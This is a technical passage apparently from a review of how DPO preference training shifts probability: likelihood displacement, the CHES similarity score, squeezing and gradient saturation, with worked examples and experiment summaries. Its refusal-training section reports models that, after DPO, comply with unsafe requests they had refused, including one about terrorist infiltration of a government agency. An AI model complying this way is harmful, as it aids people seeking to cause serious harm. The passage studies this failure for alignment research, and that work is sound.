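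These errors may partly average out in longer responses. Two 200-token responses have 40,000 coefficients in each double sum, and the general direction of the embeddings could well matter more than any single coefficient, though this needs to be tested empirically.

### The percentile test

Razin and colleagues tested the measures on 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and on the 9,691 human comparisons in AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they scored all the pairs and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They then ran DPO afresh on each subset and recorded how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

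On UltraFeedback, CHES ordered the subsets perfectly for all the models. The higher a subset's percentile, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a related loss that pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities towards a fixed target.

Edit distance and last-embedding similarity failed the same test. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by either measure, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset, and the few decreases were small. This is consistent with the controlled experiments of Pal and colleagues, because the most similar 512 of 5,000 pairs make up about a tenth of the data, and in a general chat dataset most of those pairs may not be near copies.

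The training runs lasted only 16 updates, which is one epoch on 512 pairs at a batch size of 32. Short runs suit a score that describes the starting model, but they don't show how long the ranking stays accurate as the embeddings change. It's reassuring that the ranking held up with RMSProp, an optimizer similar to Adam, rather than plain gradient descent. It also held up at learning rates five times higher and two times lower.

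The test compares groups of pairs, not individual pairs. All 512 pairs in a subset train the same model, so part of a fall could come from the spillover between pairs that Kim and colleagues describe. A score computed on one pair at a time can't capture this spillover. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues calculate how much a second pair adds to the rate of change of the first pair's chosen token. This contribution is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings times a coefficient. If the pairs share no tokens, the coefficient is the probability of the second pair's rejected token after the first prompt, minus the probability of the second pair's chosen token after that same prompt.

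For example, suppose the first prompt's chosen token is "Yes" and the second pair prefers "Sure" to "Never". After the first prompt, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and "Never" a probability of 0.01, so the coefficient is 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19. If the prompts' embeddings have a positive inner product, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "Yes" after the first prompt. This drop is caused by similarity between the prompts, which none of the four measures includes.

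### Response length

Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with a high CHES score often have a longer rejected response, while pairs with a low score tend to have a longer chosen response. This happens because hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the embeddings of different responses are positive. The score adds one inner product for every combination of a chosen and a rejected position, and subtracts one for every combination of two chosen positions. When the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, the score therefore adds more inner products than it subtracts, which tends to make it higher.

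In the extreme case where every inner product equals 1, the embeddings carry no information about content. A pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected response would then score 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. Swapping the labels would change the score to 15,000 − 22,500 = −7,500.

The score's correlation with length is at least partly justified, because a longer rejected response tends to make displacement easier to trigger. But filtering out the highest-scoring pairs leaves a dataset in which the chosen response is more often the longer one, and DPO on that dataset could teach the model to write longer responses.

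To avoid this bias, Razin and colleagues define a length-normalized version, which uses average embeddings in place of sums:

normalized CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ / (n⁺ n⁻) − ‖H⁺‖² / (n⁺)²

Here n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. In the extreme case above, the normalized score is 0 for both labelings. Normalization can also change the sign of a score. Suppose the chosen response with the sum (3, 1) has two tokens and the rejected one with the sum (4, 2) has four. The raw score is 4, but the normalized score is 14/8 − 10/4 = −0.75.

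The normalized score is closer to ordinary similarity. If the two average embeddings have the same norm, the score is at most 0 and reaches 0 only when they are identical. Razin and colleagues used this version to filter refusal data, where it tended to rank pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, above pairs with one of each.

The evidence for the two versions therefore comes from different experiments. The percentile test used the raw score, so it doesn't show that the normalized score would order UltraFeedback subsets equally well. It also had no baseline that used length alone. Ranking pairs by how much longer the rejected response is would take almost no compute and might reproduce much of the ordering. The outcome measure might make this more likely, because the lowest-scoring subsets contain long chosen responses, whose log-probabilities rise more for the same gain per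 token.

### The likelihood gap under the reference model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, classify pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. They label a pair "noisy" if the difference is at most 3, meaning that neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other, and train on noisy pairs with a different method. "Noisy" here doesn't mean that the preference is wrong. They call the difference a margin, but it isn't the DPO margin.

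The gap takes little extra computation because the DPO loss already requires both log-probabilities, but it is only loosely related to similarity. Identical responses have a gap of zero, and near copies often have a small one, but a small gap doesn't imply that the responses are alike. The chickpea curry and the salad could easily have similar log-probabilities by coincidence. Near copies can also have a large gap. If the model gives the correct sign in the proof a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, that token alone contributes 4.6 to the difference, which is over the threshold.

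A fixed threshold also tends to select short responses. To stay below a gap of 3, two 300-token responses have to agree to within 0.01 per token on average, while two 10-token responses can differ by 0.3 per token.

Chen and colleagues compared DPO on all of UltraFeedback with DPO on only the pairs above the threshold. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Starting model | All pairs | Gap above 3 only |
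| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 |

No difference exceeds 0.33 points. Repeated runs of Chen and colleagues' own method on Mistral-7B Instruct had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so these differences could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is an imperfect proxy for ambiguous pairs and suggest that CHES might separate pairs more accurately, but they did not test this. The table also gives only indirect evidence about displacement, because a benchmark win rate can stay the same while the chosen responses lose probability.

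*P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, uses a similar quantity for a different purpose. The method starts with 5,733 pairs that the model generated itself and keeps those whose log-probability difference under the reference model falls in the central 95% of the distribution, on the grounds that pairs at either extreme are less useful for training. The difference is signed, so at both extremes one response is much more likely than the other. If the distribution is centered near zero, the filter keeps the pairs that Chen and colleagues set aside.

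### Independent tests and cutoffs

Other groups have rarely tested CHES, and the percentile experiment seems to have no independent replication. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) comes closest. It scored UltraFeedback with CHES, kept either 50% or 90% of the pairs, and compared the trained models with models trained using other remedies for displacement. This tests whether removing pairs improves the final model, not whether CHES predicts which chosen responses will become less likely. A pair could cause displacement and still teach the model something useful, and the paper argues against discarding such pairs.

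The same paper reports that CHES scoring adds 50 minutes for UltraFeedback, while the quality ratings its own method uses add no time. That is short compared with a training run, but developers have to repeat the scoring for every new model because CHES depends on the model's hidden embeddings. They can't compute it for a model whose API returns only text. If the starting model is also the reference model, one forward pass could in principle supply both the embeddings for CHES and the log-probabilities for DPO.

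None of the measures has an established cutoff for "too similar". Zero isn't a reliable cutoff for CHES, even though the simplified expression changes sign there, because the terms CHES leaves out can also shift the chosen response's probability. That probability can therefore rise despite a positive score or fall despite a negative one. In practice, researchers rank the pairs and keep a share that varies widely between studies. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tried 50% and 90%, while Razin and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of their refusal data.

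## Which responses gain the lost probability

Other responses gain whatever probability the chosen response loses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the gaining responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a burglary and the chosen response is "I can't help with that." A shift to "Sorry, I won't help with this" is benign because the model still refuses, but a shift to a list of tools makes the model less safe, even though the preference label was correct.

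The DPO loss and the chosen response's log-probability can be the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires sampling responses from the trained model and judging them.

A response of ordinary length has a negligible amount of probability to lose. A fall in its log-probability from −40 to −45 frees about 4 parts in 10¹⁸. Users would notice only if a whole class of responses, such as refusals, became rarer, so the harm depends on whether training also lowers the probability of responses that resemble the chosen one. But a one-token response can hold most of the probability by itself, which makes it the easiest case to analyze.

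### Which tokens gain

Write u_z for the unembedding of token z, u⁺ and u⁻ for those of the chosen and rejected tokens, and h for the hidden embedding after the prompt. The score of token z is ⟨u_z, h⟩. Its log-probability is this score minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token, so the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities is ⟨u⁺ − u⁻, h⟩. DPO widens the gap, and the direction in which h widens it fastest is u⁺ − u⁻. A step of size C along that direction changes the score of any other token by

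C⟨u_z, u⁺ − u⁻⟩

Razin and colleagues prove that, apart from the chosen and rejected tokens, the tokens that gain most in log-probability are those whose unembeddings align best with the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. A token can align well with this difference without resembling the chosen token.

In a one-dimensional example, the unembeddings are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and h starts at 0, so all three tokens are equally likely. "No" is the chosen response and "Never" is the rejected one. The difference u⁺ − u⁻ is 1 − 2 = −1, so a step of size 1 moves h to −1.

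| Token | Unembedding | Score after the step | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (chosen) | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | −2 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Yes | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

"No" is now e times as likely as "Never", so the loss has fallen as intended. But "No" has lost two thirds of its probability, all of which has gone to "Yes".

If "No" is instead the chosen token and "Yes" the rejected one, the difference is 2 and h moves to 2. The probability of "No" again falls, to 0.12, but "Never" rises to 0.88 and "Yes" falls to nearly zero. The chosen token loses about as much probability as before, but the displacement is benign because "Never" is close in meaning to "No".

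Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so probability can move in more ways. For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes negative versus positive meaning and the second encodes emphasis, with the chosen response "No" at (2, 0) and the rejected response "Never" at (2, 1). Their shared negative meaning cancels in the difference, which is (0, −1). The casual responses "nah" at (2, −1) and "yeah" at (−2, −1) then gain the same amount, despite their opposite meanings, because the difference is zero in the first coordinate.

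Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for catastrophic displacement. They split u⁺ − u⁻ into a part along u⁺ and a part at right angles to it, and the second part was longer for every model and pair of tokens in their main single-token experiments. Since unembeddings are known to encode meaning roughly linearly, movement at right angles to the unembedding of "No" can favor tokens unrelated to it. The measured lengths show that large shifts of this kind are possible, but they don't predict which token will gain probability.

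### Why frozen embeddings give a different answer

The calculation above leaves out one part of the update, because DPO also changes the unembeddings. It moves u⁺ towards h and u⁻ away from it, which raises the chosen token's score. (In the example this part was zero, since h was zero.) With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and ū for the average of all unembeddings weighted by the tokens' probabilities, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

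(1 − p⁺ + p⁻)‖h‖² + ⟨u⁺ − ū, u⁺ − u⁻⟩

The first term comes from the unembeddings and is never negative, while the second comes from the hidden embedding and can have either sign. In the one-dimensional example, ū is 2/3, so the second term is (1/3) × (−1), and "No" loses probability from the start. Expanding the second term gives −⟨u⁺, u⁻⟩, so it pushes probability down more when the two unembeddings are more aligned. This formalizes the idea that similar responses cause displacement.

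Yuan and colleagues' proof that the chosen token always gains probability assumes a frozen hidden embedding, so it covers only the first term. Razin and colleagues prove the same result without assuming equally likely tokens. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The chosen label's gain in the single-token GPT-2 runs is compatible with both, because the second term can be positive or too small to matter.

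Combining the two theorems by Razin and colleagues gives a condition for another token z to gain on the chosen one:

⟨u_z − u⁺, u⁺ − u⁻⟩ > ‖h‖²

This helps explain how a token's probability can collapse from 0.99. At that level, its log-probability hardly changes in one step, but a token that satisfies the condition keeps gaining on it and can eventually overtake it. Near-duplicates of the chosen token, such as the same word with a space in front, might satisfy the condition if they lie slightly further along u⁺ − u⁻.

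### One prompt, one token

Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used the 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. One example in a talk by Razin asks whether the model would say "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals".

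They first ran one epoch of SFT with one-word labels. Prompts that expressed the trait received a random label from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", and the others received a word such as "Yes" or "Sure". Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten random prompts. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training couldn't explain the results.

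The drops in this table are averages over the runs. The last two columns list tokens that were among the three largest gainers in at least one run. "␣" marks a leading space.

| Model | Preference | Largest drop of the chosen token | Contrary tokens gaining by step 5 | Main gains by step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, in 8 of 8 runs | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
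| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes in 2 of 10 runs, Yeah in 1 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, Perhaps, No and Never, in 1 of 5 runs each | Sure +0.86 |

The average drop in the chosen token's probability ranges from 0.21 to 0.96. Earlier work attributed displacement to small models, large datasets, long responses or the SFT phase. The first three are not necessary causes, because displacement occurred in an 8B model trained on one prompt with one-token responses. Razin and colleagues ruled out SFT as a necessary cause by repeating the experiment on base models, where the chosen token's probability still dropped by 0.10 to 0.99.

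The fourth column fits the theory. When the chosen and rejected tokens have opposite meanings, the lost probability goes to variants of the chosen token. Contrary tokens gain probability only when the two are near-synonyms.

Each drop is the largest fall between any two steps of training, so it can be larger than the net change from start to finish. DPO had often raised the probability before it fell. For example, the probability of OLMo's "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps before falling from 0.96. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was more likely at the end of the run than at the start, so no displacement occurred by the before-and-after definition.

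The catastrophic gains were also mostly temporary, and only OLMo showed them consistently. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5. By step 25 most of the probability was on "no" with a leading space, and at step 100 it was still on variants of "no", so a longer run would have looked benign. This is only partly reassuring, because developers usually train on each pair once or a few times, and an ordinary run might stop in the early phase.

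The starting model matters too. Without SFT, OLMo no longer moved probability to "Yes", but Gemma did, by 0.40 at step 5 in seven of ten runs. These experiments are good evidence that catastrophic displacement can happen with only two similar tokens, but they don't measure how often it happens.

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

The theory is less informative for longer responses. Razin and colleagues derive a sum like the one behind CHES for any third response, but nobody knows whether its coefficients tend to be positive or negative. So they turned to a task where a judge can easily sort the responses into good and bad.

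The experiment aimed to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. It used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, with about 370 for training and the other 65 for testing. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one. Training lasted one epoch at β = 0.1.

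After DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the test prompts. Chen and colleagues report that Gemma initially refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO. The usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

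The makeup of the pairs may explain this. Since the models refused so often, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. On those pairs, DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Each step lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, and the log-probabilities of the chosen refusals fell as well. The reward model's ranking of refusals doesn't seem to be the cause, since breaking ties at random led to similar results.

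Another result shows that probability moving to responses with the opposite meaning can't be the full explanation. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two compliant answers, and the refusal rate fell in both cases. The "No" and "Never" analogy predicts this fall for pairs of refusals, but it predicts a rise for pairs of compliant answers, because probability should move from compliance to refusal. Perhaps the probability moved to other compliant answers instead, and the change spread to prompts that the model used to refuse.

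The high learning rate may also have made the falls in probability larger. Razin and colleagues chose the largest of five rates at which the loss still ended lower than it began, which was 50 times the rate in their single-token experiments. The loss did not reveal the problem because it still decreased.

### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues compared plain DPO with three alternatives. The first adds an SFT term to the loss, which rewards a higher log-probability for the chosen response. The second replaces the original pairs with "gold" pairs of human-labeled responses from various other models. Each gold pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer. The third keeps only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES score.

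| Training | Pairs | Learning rate | Effect on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | About 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Large fall |
| DPO with SFT term | About 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | About 370 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | No fall |
| DPO on lowest-CHES 5% | About 18 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering beat the SFT term even though Razin and colleagues had tuned the term's weight to maximize the refusal rate on the training prompts. This is impressive for a dataset of about 18 pairs. Training on the gold pairs also raised the log-probability of their chosen responses, as the theory predicts for dissimilar pairs. But these pairs came from other models and were trained on with a lower learning rate, so dissimilarity wasn't the only difference.

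The filtering result has a similar problem. At a batch size of 32, one epoch on 18 pairs is a single update, while the full dataset takes about twelve. Some of the benefit could therefore come from stopping early. Early stopping can't explain all of it, because refusals rose above their initial level, but the comparison doesn't include a random 5% of the pairs, which would have separated the effect of filtering from that of fewer updates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and beyond that refusal rates fell again. Keeping a larger share adds pairs that are more similar and also increases the number of updates, so this result doesn't separate the two effects either.

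A simpler filter that kept only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer might also have worked. These pairs tend to have low CHES scores, and the judge's labels already identify them. If this filter had the same effect, the refusal study would support training on dissimilar pairs, but not selecting them by CHES score in particular. CHES would be more valuable in tasks without such labels.

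### Probability moving to the likeliest outputs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the chosen response's falling probability differently, starting from the push against the rejected response. In a single context where token scores can be adjusted freely, lowering the rejected token's log-probability reduces its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest score increase and gains probability at the expense of all the rest. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

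For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 2:

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest | 0.70 | +1.40 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.18 | 0.03 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.98 | 0.0004 |

The rejected token could lose at most 0.01 in probability, but the most likely token gained 0.17, mostly from tokens that training never rejected. If the chosen response is the second token, it loses more than half of its probability. Training also lowers a rejected token's score most when the token is unlikely, because the decrease is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

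In their experiments, DPO lowered the log-probability of even unrelated responses faster than SFT did, while probability shifted to the model's greedy output, the response it produces by always taking the most likely next token. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the same effect to models that repeat themselves. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the effect to rejected responses that are "easy" negatives. The loss on such pairs is already small, but the gradient weight often doesn't shrink enough to stop training from pushing the rejected response's probability down further.

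Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't cause displacement in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyzed, which has one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. The chosen token can't lose probability there. In the four-token example, DPO pushes the second token up as well as pushing the rejected token down. Both pushes share the same context, so their effects on all the other tokens cancel exactly. The second token's score rises by 2, the rejected token's falls by 2, and the second token ends with probability 0.65.

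This objection is correct for single-token responses, but squeezing can still occur in longer ones. After the two responses diverge, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens from contexts that never occur in the chosen one. The downward push on these tokens has no upward push in the same context to cancel it. Probability can then move to the model's most likely continuation, and because the weights are shared, this change can also affect predictions in the chosen response's contexts. If so, squeezing should matter most for dissimilar responses, and movement of the hidden embedding for similar ones. This seems a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts, but it needs a direct test.

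*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same fixed-embedding setting and justifies it by noting that several of its phenomena also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. This supports the setting as a description of what happens in those models, but the mechanism could still differ, because two different mechanisms can produce the same falling curves.

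The refusal study allows a rough comparison of the accounts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO, so a refusal was probably its most likely output for most of them. If squeezing had dominated, refusals should have become more common. Instead, they became much rarer, which squeezing alone can't easily explain.

### When displacement is harmless

If probability does move to the model's most likely outputs, the consequences depend on how good those outputs are. After careful SFT, a model usually gives decent answers to everyday questions, so little is lost when it replaces the wording of a chosen response with its own. In the chickpea and spinach question, a fall in the probability of one curry recipe does no harm if the model suggests a different curry instead. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success on general instruction following as a sign that displacement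 is often benign there. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because a model can improve overall despite some harmful displacement.

Lost probability is more likely to go to bad responses when a task has few correct answers. Suppose displacement moves 0.2 of the probability from correct responses to a random mixture of alternatives. Bad responses gain 0.02 if 90% of the alternatives are acceptable, but 0.19 if only 5% are. Several groups have found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues count these results as catastrophic displacement, since almost any response that replaces a correct solution is wrong.

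The share of correct texts among the responses that gain probability matters more than the number of correct texts. A proof has many correct wordings, so a model that shifts from "a square is never negative" to "squares are at least zero" is still correct. But in the pair of proofs that differ by one sign, a small change in the wrong place makes the whole response invalid. DPO can also harm reasoning in ways other than displacement, for instance by teaching the model to prefer a longer or more confident style, so a lower benchmark score doesn't prove that displacement caused the drop.

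Having many acceptable responses available doesn't guarantee that the lost probability will go to one of them. There are many good ways to decline a request, so probability could have moved harmlessly from one refusal to another. In the refusal study it moved to compliance instead, probably because training on most of the pairs lowered the probability of refusals as a class.

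## Why pairs the model already separates give almost no gradient

DPO scales each pair's update by the gradient weight, σ(−margin), which shrinks quickly as the margin grows. The log-ratio gap in this table is the margin before multiplication by β. It measures how much log-probability the chosen response has gained on the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

| Log-ratio gap | Margin at β = 0.1 | Gradient weight |
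| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |

A pair's update is about 75 times smaller at a margin of 5 than at a margin of 0, if the gradients of its two responses haven't changed. Researchers call this saturation.

### An exponential bound on the gradient

For a pair with margin m, the length of the loss gradient is β · σ(−m) · ‖g_w − g_l‖. The weight σ(−m) equals 1/(1 + e^m), which is always less than e^(−m). If neither response's gradient is longer than some number M, their difference can't be longer than 2M. Together, these give

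‖∇loss‖ ≤ 2Mβ · e^(−m)

*PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on molecule design, derives this bound when comparing DPO with the likelihood loss it uses instead. At margin zero, the bound is at least twice the gradient's true length. At margin 5, e^(−5) is 0.00674 and the weight is 0.00669, so almost all of the remaining gap between the bound and the true length comes from replacing ‖g_w − g_l‖ with 2M.

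Lawrence and colleagues also assume that the margin is at least proportional to the number of token edits between the two responses. The gradient then shrinks exponentially as the number of edits grows. But this assumption can't hold at the start of an ordinary DPO run, when every margin is zero.

### Every pair starts with the same weight

When training starts from the reference model, even a pair with an obviously better chosen response starts with a gradient weight of 0.5. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −80. The chosen response is already e⁴⁰ times as likely, but neither log-probability has changed yet, so the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5. A pair with log-probabilities of −80 and −40 starts with the same weight. The weight on easy pairs becomes small later because their margins grow quickly during training.

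If every weight is 0.5, the first gradient should be proportional to β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found that the first gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses no reference model, so a pair can be saturated before training begins. It defines a response's reward as β times its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a target margin γ. Its gradient weight is σ(γ − β · gap), where the gap is the chosen response's average minus the rejected one's. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.3, the gap is 0.5. With β = 10 and γ = 0, the weight at the first step is 0.0067, while it would be 0.5 in DPO. Raising γ to 3 increases the SimPO weight to 0.119.

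Pairs can also start with unequal gradient weights if the developer keeps the old reference model for a second round of DPO, because the margins from the first round carry over.

### How quickly a pair gains margin

A simplified model shows why some margins grow faster than others. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with its linear approximation around the starting point. Each response then has a fixed feature vector, which can be its gradient at the start of training. If the chosen and rejected responses have vectors g_w and g_l, their difference is δ = g_w − g_l. The pair's margin is m = β⟨v, δ⟩, where v is the change in the parameters from the starting point. Each step on the pair moves v along δ by an amount proportional to βσ(−m).

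For one pair trained alone with very small steps, the margin grows at the rate

dm/dt = β²‖δ‖² · σ(−m) = β²‖δ‖² / (1 + e^m)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Moving 1 + e^m to the left-hand side and integrating from margin zero gives

m + e^m − 1 = β²‖δ‖² t

The time needed to reach a given margin is therefore inversely proportional to ‖δ‖², the squared difference of the two gradients. These times are in units of 1/β²:

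| Squared difference | Time to margin 2 | Time to margin 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 152 |

The pair with squared difference 20 saturates twenty times faster than the pair with squared difference 1. Going from a margin of 2 to 5 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 2, so the margin of a saturated pair barely grows.

A pair is "easy" here if the gradients of its two responses differ a lot, whether or not their quality does. A long response has more tokens contributing to its gradient, so the margin between two long, unrelated answers could grow quickly even if a judge scores them 7.5 and 7.4.

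Training curves are consistent with this account. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, models trained on pairs with larger quality gaps reduced their loss faster and ended with larger margins. Those pairs were probably also less similar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference in gradients. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) proves an upper bound on how far DPO moves the weights. The bound is looser for behaviors whose preferred and dispreferred examples are more distinguishable in the model's representations. In measurements on five behaviors, the weights moved faster for the more distinguishable ones.

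The model with one pair leaves out how other pairs affect its margin. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives how the margin of one example changes when DPO trains on many at once. Examples with highly correlated embeddings strongly affect each other's margins, and the direction of the effect depends on whether they share the same preference. A pair with a small ‖δ‖² can therefore still saturate early if training includes hundreds of other pairs with the same distinction.

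### Nearly identical pairs also give small updates

A pair can have a small gradient without being saturated. The length of the gradient is the weight times β‖δ‖, and ‖δ‖ shrinks as the two response gradients become more alike. In the earlier example with ‖g_w‖² = 4 and ‖g_l‖² = 9, ‖δ‖² falls from 11 to 1 as the inner product rises from 1 to 6.

The margin shows whether a pair gives little gradient because the model already separates the two responses or because they are nearly identical. In the first case, the margin is large and the loss is near zero. In the second, the margin can stay near zero for much of training, with a loss near 0.69 and a weight near 0.5.

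Two responses that differ in only one token still give some gradient. At the position where they differ, the model's probabilities are the same for both responses, so they cancel when one prediction error is subtracted from the other. This leaves +1 for the chosen token and −1 for the rejected one, whatever the probabilities are. The two proofs with different signs therefore start with roughly one token's worth of difference, plus whatever the shared suffix adds because it follows a different token in each proof. Two unrelated 200-token answers can start with hundreds of tokens' worth of difference.

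### What dominates the batch once easy pairs saturate

Both kinds of pair have small gradients at some point, but at different times. In the linearized model, when the pair with squared difference 20 reaches margin 5, the pair with squared difference 1 has only reached margin 1.9. In units of β, their gradient lengths change as follows:

| | Squared difference 20 | Squared difference 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
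| At the start | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| When the first pair reaches margin 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The less similar pair's gradient is more than four times as long as the other's at the start of training, but only about a quarter as long by the end. This suggests that training gradually shifts towards similar pairs. At any given moment, the longest gradients in this model come from pairs with a margin of about 0.9. Less similar pairs have already saturated, and the responses in more similar pairs differ too little to produce a long gradient.

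Mislabeled pairs can dominate for another reason. If most of the data teaches a distinction correctly, training on the correct pairs can push the margin of a mislabeled one below zero, and its weight rises towards 1. For example, take a batch of 100 pairs:

| Pairs | Squared difference | Margin later in training | Share of total gradient length at the start | Share later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
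| 80 easy | 20 | 5 | 91% | 10% |
| 15 similar | 1 | 1.9 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 mislabeled | 20 | −2 | 6% | 82% |

(The shares add up the lengths of the individual gradients. The length of the combined batch gradient also depends on their directions.)

This consequence is inferred from the formulas and has not been established experimentally. It also depends on how much training on one pair affects the others. A mislabeled pair trained alone saturates as fast as a correct one, and a large model could memorize many wrong labels over several epochs.

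Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *CompassDPO*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on safety comparisons and tracked the share of each batch's gradient energy that came from the top 30% of pairs. That share rose during training, while the model's margin and accuracy on validation pairs stalled or got worse. But they trained for three epochs to make the effect visible, instead of the one epoch in their main experiments, and they did not report whether the dominant pairs had similar responses or were mislabeled.

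Their remedy gives a further clue. CompassDPO partly caps the highest losses in a batch. After a warm-up period, it also mixes in a reversed label for a few pairs that the model orders against their label. They measured how often a judge model found the trained model's response safer than the dataset's chosen response:

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | CompassDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 44.2% | 59.9% |
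| 30% | 41.8% | 55.1% |

When Liu and colleagues added wrong labels, CompassDPO's advantage shrank slightly but remained large. If mislabeled pairs were the main problem, the advantage should probably have grown, unless the original dataset already contained many of them. Removing the capped part of the batch also lowered a Llama model's general capability scores, so at least some high-loss pairs were worth learning from.

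### Choosing and adapting β

A smaller β delays saturation, because the same log-ratio gap then gives a smaller margin. But β also multiplies the whole gradient. This table gives the product β · σ(−m), which leaves out only the factor ‖δ‖:

| Log-ratio gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

Reducing β tenfold makes the update ten times smaller at first and only makes it larger once the pair is well separated. Kruzhilov models training as ending when the product of β and the sigmoid weight falls to a tolerance τ, below which noise hides any progress. The log-ratio gap at that point is log(β/τ − 1)/β. If β is at most 2τ, the gradient starts at or below the tolerance. As β increases beyond 2τ, the final gap grows until β ≈ 4.6τ, then shrinks because pairs saturate earlier.

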